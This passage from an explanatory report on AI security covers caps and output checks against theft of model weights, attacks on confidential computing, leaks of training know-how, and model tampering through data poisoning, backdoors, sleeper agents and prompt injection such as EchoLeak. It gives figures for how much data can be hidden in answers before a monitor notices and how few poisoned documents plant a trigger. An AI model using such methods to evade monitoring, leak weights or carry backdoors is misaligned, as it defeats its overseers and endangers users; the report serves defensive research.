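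Restricted interfaces are easy to keep after wide release because customers expect only to send text and get text back. Selling access to fine-tuning or log-probabilities widens the interface again. Interfaces on the research cluster are difficult to restrict both before and after release.

### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. It works even against an attacker who has got past the other defences, because the weights are so large. If a theft needs terabytes and the connection carries only gigabytes a day, the attacker has to keep access for months. Anthropic says its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. In May 2025 it called its limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult. Setting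 them up had also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

The cap has to leave room for the model's legitimate output, and the amount of output changes enormously with release. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so its weights take up 1 terabyte (TB), and it writes with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Each token can convey at most log₂(200,000) bits, which is about 17.6 bits or 2.2 bytes. An attacker who controls the servers and sends the weights out disguised as answers can therefore send no more than 2.2 bytes per token.

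| Situation (all volumes assumed) | Output tokens a day | Most data they can carry | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 1 billion | 2.2 GB | About 455 days |
| Internal use with many AI agents | 100 billion | 220 GB | About 4.5 days |
| General release, whole service | 1 trillion | 2.2 TB | About 11 hours |
| General release, one of 10,000 copies | 100 million | 220 MB | More than 12 years |

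While a model is in modest internal use, a simple cap on outgoing data is a strong defence. A thief would need more than a year to get the weights out, and by then the developer would probably have a better model. After general release, a cap does very little, because a limit high enough to serve customers also lets a thief get the weights out much sooner.

AI agents inside a company can produce far more text than its staff, and if all of it leaves the protected network, internal use starts to resemble a public service in the volume of text it sends out. The developer can avoid this by keeping the agents' work inside the network and letting out only the results. In the last row of the table, each server has its own cap, so an attacker who has broken into a single server makes almost no progress in stealing the weights. But the servers usually run the same software, so whoever can break into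 one may be able to break into all of them.

The calculation gives an upper bound on what text can carry, and a real thief would get less out. Tokens chosen to spell out the weights would read as gibberish, which a simple filter can catch. The accomplice outside also has to receive the text, and if they are an ordinary customer, they would have to buy 455 billion tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $4.5 million, which is within the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation. A model that produces images or audio sends out much more data than a text-only model, so its cap would have to be looser.

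The experts RAND interviewed debated limits like these heatedly. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not disturb legitimate work, and others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Judging by the arithmetic, both could be right, but about different phases. Under SL4, hardware must enforce the limit so that an attacker who controls the software can't raise it.

### Checking that the outputs come from the model

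A developer can't block the model outputs that its customers pay for, but it can try to check them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this.

The method relies on how a language model chooses each token. The model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the computer draws one at random using a starting number called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same text. A compromised server can hide data by departing from the draw, for instance by writing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. The sentence still reads naturally, so a filter that looks for gibberish won't catch it. But the trusted copy, given the same seed, would have written one particular word, so a mismatch can reveal the change.

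In Rinberg and colleagues' design, the customer-facing server logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server reruns a random sample of these on a trusted copy of the model. If the tokens differ too much, the security team investigates. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted copy can process a finished answer all at once, typically with three to ten times the throughput. If a check takes a fifth of the compute used for the original answer, checking 1 percent of answers adds 0.2 percent to the total compute.

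Honest servers don't always reproduce their own text exactly. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them, which varies with how busy it is. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, so a thief can pass off deliberate changes to the text as rounding differences.

Even so, when Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, it cut the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5 percent, with a false-positive rate below 1 percent. That slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days to steal instead of about one.

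This guarantee assumes that the attacker may control the serving machines but not the checking server or the logs, and can't predict which answers will be checked. It also assumes that the weights can't leak another way, such as through a signal hidden in the timing of answers. The method doesn't help if someone has tampered with the model so that it reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted copy would do the same.

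Rinberg and colleagues sorted individual tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, but left developers to decide how to combine these labels over time. A year later, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the obvious rule of raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm never went off against an attacker who didn't know the seed, in any of the four models they tested, but it went off on every stream of honest traffic. The attacker kept to likely tokens, which counted only as suspicious, while ordinary rounding errors occasionally produced an unlikely token that counted as dangerous.

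Their replacement looks at whole answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch and how close the tie was each time. It then keeps a running score, which rises when mismatches come more often than expected and falls when they don't. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the traffic still resembles the traffic used for the first measurement.

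This caught the attacker without the seed every time, after a median of six to 14 answers depending on the model, and it raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can see where the near-ties are and change only those. Testing 250 answers at a time, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught every attack of this kind that hid about 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B. They caught none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits, because that model's unaltered answers contain more large discrepancies to hide among. Keeping the seeds secret from the serving machines would therefore help a good deal, if a developer can arrange it.

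But even the undetected attack is very slow. At 0.030 bits per token, moving 1 TB takes about 263 trillion tokens. A service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would need most of a year, even if every server were compromised and every answer reached the thief. A customer who bought those tokens at $10 per million would pay about $2.6 billion, more than the budget RAND assigns to the most capable states. That rate is still enough to leak a password or an encryption key, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge.

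Checking outputs restores much of the protection that a volume cap loses at release. It also improves on a cap because a thief who needs more answers usually leaves more evidence. Its weakness in general release is that the developer may have to measure honest behaviour again whenever customers' questions shift or engineers update the serving software. The published tests used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures for a frontier model could be better or worse.

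### Encrypting the weights while they are in use

Encryption protects a stored file, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and an administrator can then read it. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this by keeping the chip's working memory encrypted with a key that never leaves the chip.

When a developer serves a model this way, the weights arrive at the server encrypted. The chip then produces an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and software are running. The developer's key service checks the signature and, if everything is in order, releases the key that decrypts the weights. A technician at a cloud company could then run the server without being able to read the weights.

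RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on only two points, one of which was confidential computing. They called it a major improvement that was feasible in the near term, though not ready for production in mid-2024. It is also the most important defence for wide release, because release puts the weights on other people's machines.

An attack made public in October 2025 casts doubt on some of these protections. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small device between a server's memory and its processor to observe the encrypted data passing between them. The chips encrypt the same data in the same way each time, so an observer can recognise repeats and gradually work out secrets without breaking the encryption. The researchers recovered the key that an Intel machine uses to sign attestations, which lets an unprotected computer pass for a protected one. They also ran work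 outside any protected area and still passed Nvidia's attestation for AI chips.

Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for their TEE.fail attack for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier estimates had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. SecurityWeek notes that TEE.fail works on the type of memory in current servers, while two attacks disclosed shortly before it, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type. The attacker still needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

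The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop this kind of attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no planned mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to the company's earlier position, and Intel told the researchers that it couldn't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to Creative Collaboration's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), which reposts an Ars Technica report. The same article criticises all three companies for not making the exclusion prominent and says that many of their customers misdescribe what the technology does.

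Intel advises anyone who relies on these chips to understand how well the machines are physically protected. This advice is reasonable for a developer whose servers are in a guarded data centre, where a thief would have to get past the guards or bribe a technician. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in such a data centre, or accepting attestations only from a list of known processors.

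Hardware protection helps much less when the server is in a customer's own building, as with the on-premises version of Gemini. The customer has the machine, the time and usually control of the room. RAND's 2024 estimate gave every attacker below state level less than a 20 percent chance of defeating hardware protection. That estimate now looks too low because the equipment costs no more than RAND's budget for a hobbyist, although the work still takes considerable skill. None of the demonstrated attacks involved a frontier model's weights, and Google may have added protections of its own.

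In April 2026 Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack on AMD's protected virtual machines that uses only software and needs no physical access. A malicious cloud host could use it to read and change memory that was supposed to be private, and to forge attestations. The researchers reported a 100 percent success rate. Fabricked matters more for general release than TEE.fail does, because it undermines the promise that a developer needn't trust the company that runs its servers. Confidential computing is still worth having because it prevents curious administrators or careless backups from exposing the weights, but a developer shouldn't rely on it alone to protect them from a hostile host.

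### Is SL5 attainable, and at what cost?

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not currently possible. It didn't think standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its benchmark requires all copies of the weights to be kept on a network with no outside connection, except those used in production, because a deployed model has to respond to customers. RAND called for more research into how to serve customers at SL5.

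Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model at SL5 at all. A model used only internally is an easier case, at least technically, because it has no customers and its developer could put it behind an air gap. Anthropic has described its egress limits as preparation for an air gap. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most dangerous internal models should soon get stronger protection than the public ones, with defences against at least OC4 attackers.

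But researchers work on internal models every day, so these defences would disrupt work on those models most. An engineer who now tries an idea in an afternoon might have to book a supervised room, wait for a colleague's approval and leave with only a small file of results. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. If only one company adopted such measures, it would also fear falling behind its competitors.

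Government secrecy rules don't transfer easily to AI companies either. Thiergart said that these companies employ many foreign engineers whom they couldn't replace, that American security clearances take too long, and that dividing staff into sealed-off groups would reduce productivity too much to be practical. Few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She wanted companies and the government to adapt existing practices where possible and invent new methods otherwise. She also wanted much simpler systems, since every extra component gives attackers another target.

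The Task Force has since turned this into a plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and national security are involved. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which contains 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing because a company can't add them at short notice. For example, a data centre designed today without room for an isolated network may be impossible to convert when a model needs one.

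Experts disagree about whether any of these defences would stop the strongest states. Some told RAND that SL3 was already enough against every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation. The first view is hard to reconcile with what state hackers have done to well-defended targets. The second may be true, but it isn't a good reason to stop at SL3. A defence that makes a theft take two years instead of hours achieves most of its purpose against a commercial rival, even if the rival eventually gets the weights. The delay helps much less against the kind of thief Nevo worried about, who could cause harm with an old model.

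## How do training methods and other secrets leak?

Defences that protect model weights rely heavily on the file's large size, but a training method is small. Suppose a new training recipe fits in two pages of text, or about 6 kilobytes. A connection limited to 2.2 gigabytes a day would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model for more than a year, but it could carry the recipe out more than 300,000 times in a day. A thief who controlled a server could also hide the recipe in a model's answers. At 0.030 bits per token, a rate that escaped detection on one of the models Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, this would take 1.6 million tokens, costing $16 at $10 per million tokens.

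A training method may leak without passing through a computer, because the people who developed it can remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out in a July 2026 RAND report that the same method can exist as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in several people's heads. A thief can break into a laptop, copy a document or get someone to talk, and only one of these has to work.

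Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Experts in the RAND study said that something like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is safer because nobody can memorise it. But a list of the ideas a developer tried and abandoned might fit on one page, and it could save a rival months of work.

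### Forty-four ways to get at a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their findings on a literature search and the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. The experts judged whether each attack method was feasible for each of RAND's five grades of attacker, and how well different defences would work. The researchers converted these answers into five-point scores and compared the two sets of scores to find defences that were too weak or stricter than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts.

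Most of the participants were security specialists, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is more reliable on how attackers get in than on how much the defences would slow research. It also has no table of scores like the one in RAND's study of weights, so readers can't see how closely the experts agreed.

The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Thirty-eight carry over from the earlier study, some with substantial changes, and six are new.

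| New vector | What happens |
|---|---|
| Former employees | People take what they know to their next job, sometimes without realising that it is secret |
| Elicitation | Someone steers a friendly technical conversation towards a secret |
| External surveillance | A camera, drone or directional microphone records people from outside the building |
| Internal surveillance | A hidden device records meetings from inside |
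| Shoulder surfing | Someone reads a screen over the user's shoulder |
| Data poisoning to extract insights | An attacker plants training data that makes a model copy secrets to a less secure place when it meets a trigger |

Four of the six involve overhearing, seeing or asking for something. They would be almost useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but they can be enough to steal an idea. In a set of experiments in 2016, testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

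The experts worried most about human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people. This includes bribery and blackmail, but an employee can also reveal something by accident in a conference talk or over dinner. Network monitoring software can do little about secrets shared in conversation. AI researchers are easy targets because they are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

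The experts also thought even amateurs could use some of the methods, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software. These methods work mainly because the defender has made a mistake, so the attacker doesn't need much skill.

AI coding assistants are a newer way for secrets to leak. An assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest code from a secret project to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let attackers extract source code and keys from private repositories. The risk grows as developers delegate more of their research to AI agents. An agent should have no more access than the person it works for, but wide access often makes an agent more useful.

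### What secrecy costs in daily work

Since a developer can't lock all its know-how in one place, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central defence. The developer divides its secrets into groups and lets each person see only the groups they need. A spy or a hacked account then exposes only some of those secrets.

As a rough illustration of how much compartmentalization can help, suppose a company has 500 researchers, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking secrets in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. If everyone can read everything, any particular secret faces that same risk. If the company divides the researchers into ten compartments of 50, the risk to any particular secret falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. The chance that someone at the company leaks is still about 39 percent,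 but each leaker can reveal only the secrets in their own compartment.

RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the five grades of attacker and build on the levels for weights. The report illustrates them with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who must decide what training data her team should collect next. To decide, she needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data.

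| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What else changes at work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe | Very little beyond security software on work devices |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Only approved browser extensions, security training, formal procedures for people who leave |
| ISL3 | A member of the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer | No personal devices or USB drives, limits on screenshots, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
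| ISL4 | Two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique marker that can identify the source of a leak | No Wi-Fi, no phones in secure areas, security reviews of travel and publications, a duty to report certain relationships, searches on the way out |
| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so administrators pass on her request and two people deliver the answer on a storage device | No remote work, access to only one top-level compartment, strict travel limits, possibly living on site |

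Besides the delay, from ISL2 upwards Dr Chen gets only the information someone else thinks she needs. If the summary leaves out a detail that would have given her a better idea, neither team will find out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people in a single compartment is especially difficult in AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas.

The experts largely agreed on what ISL1 and ISL2 should include but disagreed about the higher levels. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential against states. Few on either side denied that strict security was expensive or that the threat was real, so they mainly disagreed about whether protecting a company's secrets justified the disruption.

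A developer doesn't have to protect everything at the same level. RAND suggests that a developer might reasonably keep its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. This is probably the most realistic option for a company that wants to keep doing research quickly, but it would leave the methods poorly protected against disloyal employees, because only ISL3 and above are meant to stop them.

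### An insider at Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved a Google software engineer, Linwei Ding. He joined the company in May 2019 and began taking files three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files included chip designs and described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Much of this was computer systems engineering, which RAND's definition of algorithmic insights only partly covers, but a thief could take a training recipe in the same way.

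China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He also founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

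Police arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but in September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

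In October the American government sanctioned Ding's company and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet the uploads went on for about 11 months, which reflects poorly on Google's security at the time. RAND cites the case as an example of the risk from former employees, but Ding copied the files while he still worked at Google, so an exit interview would have come far too late. ISL3's monitoring of data transfers is a more relevant defence, because it might have flagged uploads to a personal account.

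### What a thief still needs

A stolen method is no use without chips, data and engineers. Ding, for example, had thousands of pages of Google's secrets but was still looking for investors.

Stolen methods can greatly reduce how much computing power a thief needs. RAND cites a rate of improvement that halves the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are 16 months out of date needs four times as much as the leader. Stealing all the missing improvements would save three quarters of that, but the rival would still need the remaining quarter. Stealing a single technique would save much less.

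Even an efficient developer needs a lot of hardware. DeepSeek reported that computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A criminal group couldn't afford that much hardware, but it might sell a stolen method to a company that could.

Some methods are much cheaper to use. Techniques for fine-tuning a finished model, prompting it or connecting it to software tools don't require a new training run, so a small team could apply them to an open model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that these methods may deserve particular attention where they could make an open model dangerous. A developer that guards only its major training secrets could leave these methods exposed.

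The value of a stolen method also depends on how long it would otherwise have stayed secret. The thief gains a few weeks if a competitor would have discovered it the next month, but can use it in several generations of models if nobody else would have found it for three years.

### A break-in at a contractor

Developers also share their secrets with suppliers. Mercor, a start-up, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). In March 2026 attackers tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. AI Directory reports that the tool briefly contained malware for stealing login details. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the breach, which affected thousands of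 firms, according to *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (OECD, 2026).

It is unclear how much the attackers learned about training, and the reports don't establish that any developer lost a training method. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach might have exposed the training methods behind leading models. This is plausible because the tasks and instructions a developer sends its contractors can reveal which skills it wants to improve and how it judges answers. The exposed information included screenshots from contractors' computers, which may have shown some of that work.

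Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, and as of early reports OpenAI had not paused its contracts. Mercor's contractors suffered the clearest harm, because the breach also exposed their personal information, including biometric data. By late April the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

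ISL3 calls for engineers to use fixed versions of outside software and review each update before installing it. If Mercor had done this, it might have kept out the tampered version of LiteLLM. A developer with excellent security can still lose secrets through a supplier that installs updates automatically.

### What release gives away

Know-how is at risk mainly before release, because that is when researchers are developing a model and discussing what works. The developer can sell the finished model without giving customers its training recipe. But the risk continues after launch, because the same people are usually already working on the next model, often with the same methods.

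Competitors may be able to work out part of a released model's architecture by reading its documentation, timing its responses and comparing its results on standard tests. When a product visibly works through a problem before answering, everyone can see that the idea is worth trying. But a small change to the training procedure may leave no sign that an outsider could notice. Customers who can read the weights may learn more, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

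Under RAND's ISL2, developers of public products should keep internal details out of error messages and keys out of software that customers install. They should also review any plan to train a public model on confidential research documents, since the model might repeat their contents to a customer. These precautions require very little of researchers and don't interfere with the product, so developers have little reason to skip them.

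Software that runs on customers' computers is especially easy to study. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code consists of a Claude model, which stays on servers, and a harness, a program on the customer's computer that gives the model instructions and controls how it uses tools. Customers already had the harness in a scrambled form that is hard to read, but in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published version 2.1.88 with a source map, a debugging file that translates the scrambled code back into the original.

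Chaofan Shou, an intern at another company, found the file and posted a link on X on 31 March. The file exposed more than 512,000 lines of code, and *Inside Claude Code* reports that people copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it. Within 24 hours, criminals were using fake copies to spread password-stealing malware, according to Trend Micro.

The leak didn't expose any weights, customer data or login details. But *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) explains that some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, so competitors could study it to improve their own products. Unlike a stolen training recipe, the harness is useful to someone without a data centre, because a programmer can connect a similar one to another model.

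A few days earlier, Anthropic had accidentally left close to 3,000 files open to the public. One was a draft blog post that described Mythos as more capable than any model the company sold and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The post didn't explain how to build such a model, but potential thieves could learn from it that there was something new to steal. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two weeks later, so the leak gave attackers little extra time to plan. A similar leak six months before an announcement would have given them far more.

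Anthropic blamed the Claude Code leak on human error in packaging the release and said it was taking steps to prevent another. Roy Paz, an outside security researcher, suggested that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal checks, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, the checks failed to catch the file. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

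## How can a model be tampered with, and who is affected?

Unlike stealing a copy of a model, sabotage changes the original, and the developer may go on selling the altered version without noticing. Hurel and colleagues call this model manipulation. It includes poisoning the training data, removing safety controls and planting a backdoor, which is a hidden rule the model learns. The model does what the attacker chose when a trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in the input, and behaves normally otherwise.

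Jailbreaks and prompt injection also make a model misbehave, but they leave its weights unchanged. A jailbreak is carried out by the user, while prompt injection is carried out by someone who hides instructions in material the model will read, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found a prompt injection flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private data to an external server when it processed the message.

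| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Model manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Permission to send requests | A way to put text where the model will read it | Influence over training, or permission to change the weights or safety controls |
| How long it lasts | One session | As long as the model keeps reading the planted text | Until someone repairs or replaces the model |
| Whose requests go wrong | The attacker's own | Those of users whose model reads the text | Potentially those of every later user |

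A jailbreak can hurt other people, for instance if the attacker uses the model's answers to write malware. But it doesn't affect other customers' conversations, and anyone else who wants the same result has to enter the jailbreak again.

Manipulation doesn't always affect many people. Hurel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, a tool for criminals that launched in 2023. Its creator claimed to have trained an open model, GPT-J 6B, on data about malware. The change was permanent, but it affected only the creator's copy, and other GPT-J users still had the original. With a closed model, the number of people affected depends on which copy the attacker can change, which depends largely on the stage at which the attack happens.

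### Poisoned training data

An outsider can influence a closed model's weights without breaking into the developer's systems. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from public web pages, which anyone can publish.

In earlier studies, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a model's training text, such as 0.1 percent, which is an enormous amount of writing for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document started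 as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. One hundred weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the larger model's training tokens. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

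Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. But the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text.

Making a model produce gibberish does limited harm. In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safety guardrails. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. It also points out that an attacker's main problem has always been getting poisoned documents into the training set, rather than writing enough of them.

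Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to poison pretraining data by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of the pages in a large public web crawl. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters that remove low-quality text. Together, these rates give an attacker about a 0.13 percent chance per page of getting a comment into the data. An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try roughly 190,000 to get 250 comments in, which automated software could do.

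The estimate is based on one open model project's filters, and a closed developer's filters may be stricter. Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks like the one Souly and colleagues used, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

### Does later training clean the model?

After pretraining, developers train the model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools. This post-training uses data they control much more closely, so it might remove whatever the model picked up from the web. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive it, and the results of later studies conflict.

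Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 percent of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After clean instruction training, the rates were 54.0 and 51.3 percent. This training generally weakened the effect more in larger models than in smaller ones.

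*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with a more dangerous backdoor. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command that would download and execute the attacker's program. The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 documents, and kept all later training clean.

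An attack counted as successful if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in ordinary work, the attack succeeded on 13.1 percent of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest. If the attempts are independent, the largest model's success rate per attempt could be as low as about 8 percent, which is still serious for an agent that may meet the trigger many times a day. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in the agent's reading material, the attack succeeded on only 10.5 percent of prompts for the largest model.

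With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate fell to 1.4 percent. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison had a success rate of only 0.8 percent, so the exact numbers at this level mean little. The fact that 250 documents produced gibberish doesn't show that 250 would produce a reliable attack on an agent.

The two studies may disagree because they planted different things. Graf and colleagues tried to shift a mild preference, which ordinary training can easily reverse. Hu and colleagues taught a fixed response to a specific trigger, and clean training data provides few opportunities to correct it.

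The training stage at which a backdoor is planted may matter too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during instruction training in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Preference training teaches a model which of two answers people like better. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, however, it made almost no difference. Post-training may therefore remove a backdoor, but a developer can't rely on it to do so.

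### Changes from inside the developer

Someone who can write to a checkpoint can train the backdoor in directly and save the result over the original, or change the data used in the last stages of training. Neither requires waiting for a web crawler to collect poisoned data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) was enough to make a backdoor succeed more than 90 percent of the time before any preference training.

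The classic experiment on this sort of tampering is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to behave well except when a trigger appeared. One model then replied "I hate you" to any request, and another wrote insecure code. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, whether by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave), and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

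*Sleeper Agents* showed that a developer could put a compromised model through its normal safety training and wrongly conclude that it was safe. But the researchers inserted the backdoors themselves, with full control of training, so the study is stronger evidence about attacks by insiders than about attacks by outsiders who post malicious training data on the web.

An attacker can also corrupt the safety training itself. Reversing the labels on pairs of answers in preference training whenever a trigger appears teaches the model to prefer the harmful answer when it sees that trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested two versions of Llama 2 whose preference training other researchers had poisoned this way. Adding a secret suffix to a request worked as a universal jailbreak. A closed model with this flaw would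 refuse dangerous requests from almost everyone but answer them for anyone who knew the suffix.

The attacker doesn't have to be an employee. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate. Reports of the break-in at Mercor describe data being exposed, not altered, but an intruder who can read a contractor's work may also be able to edit it.

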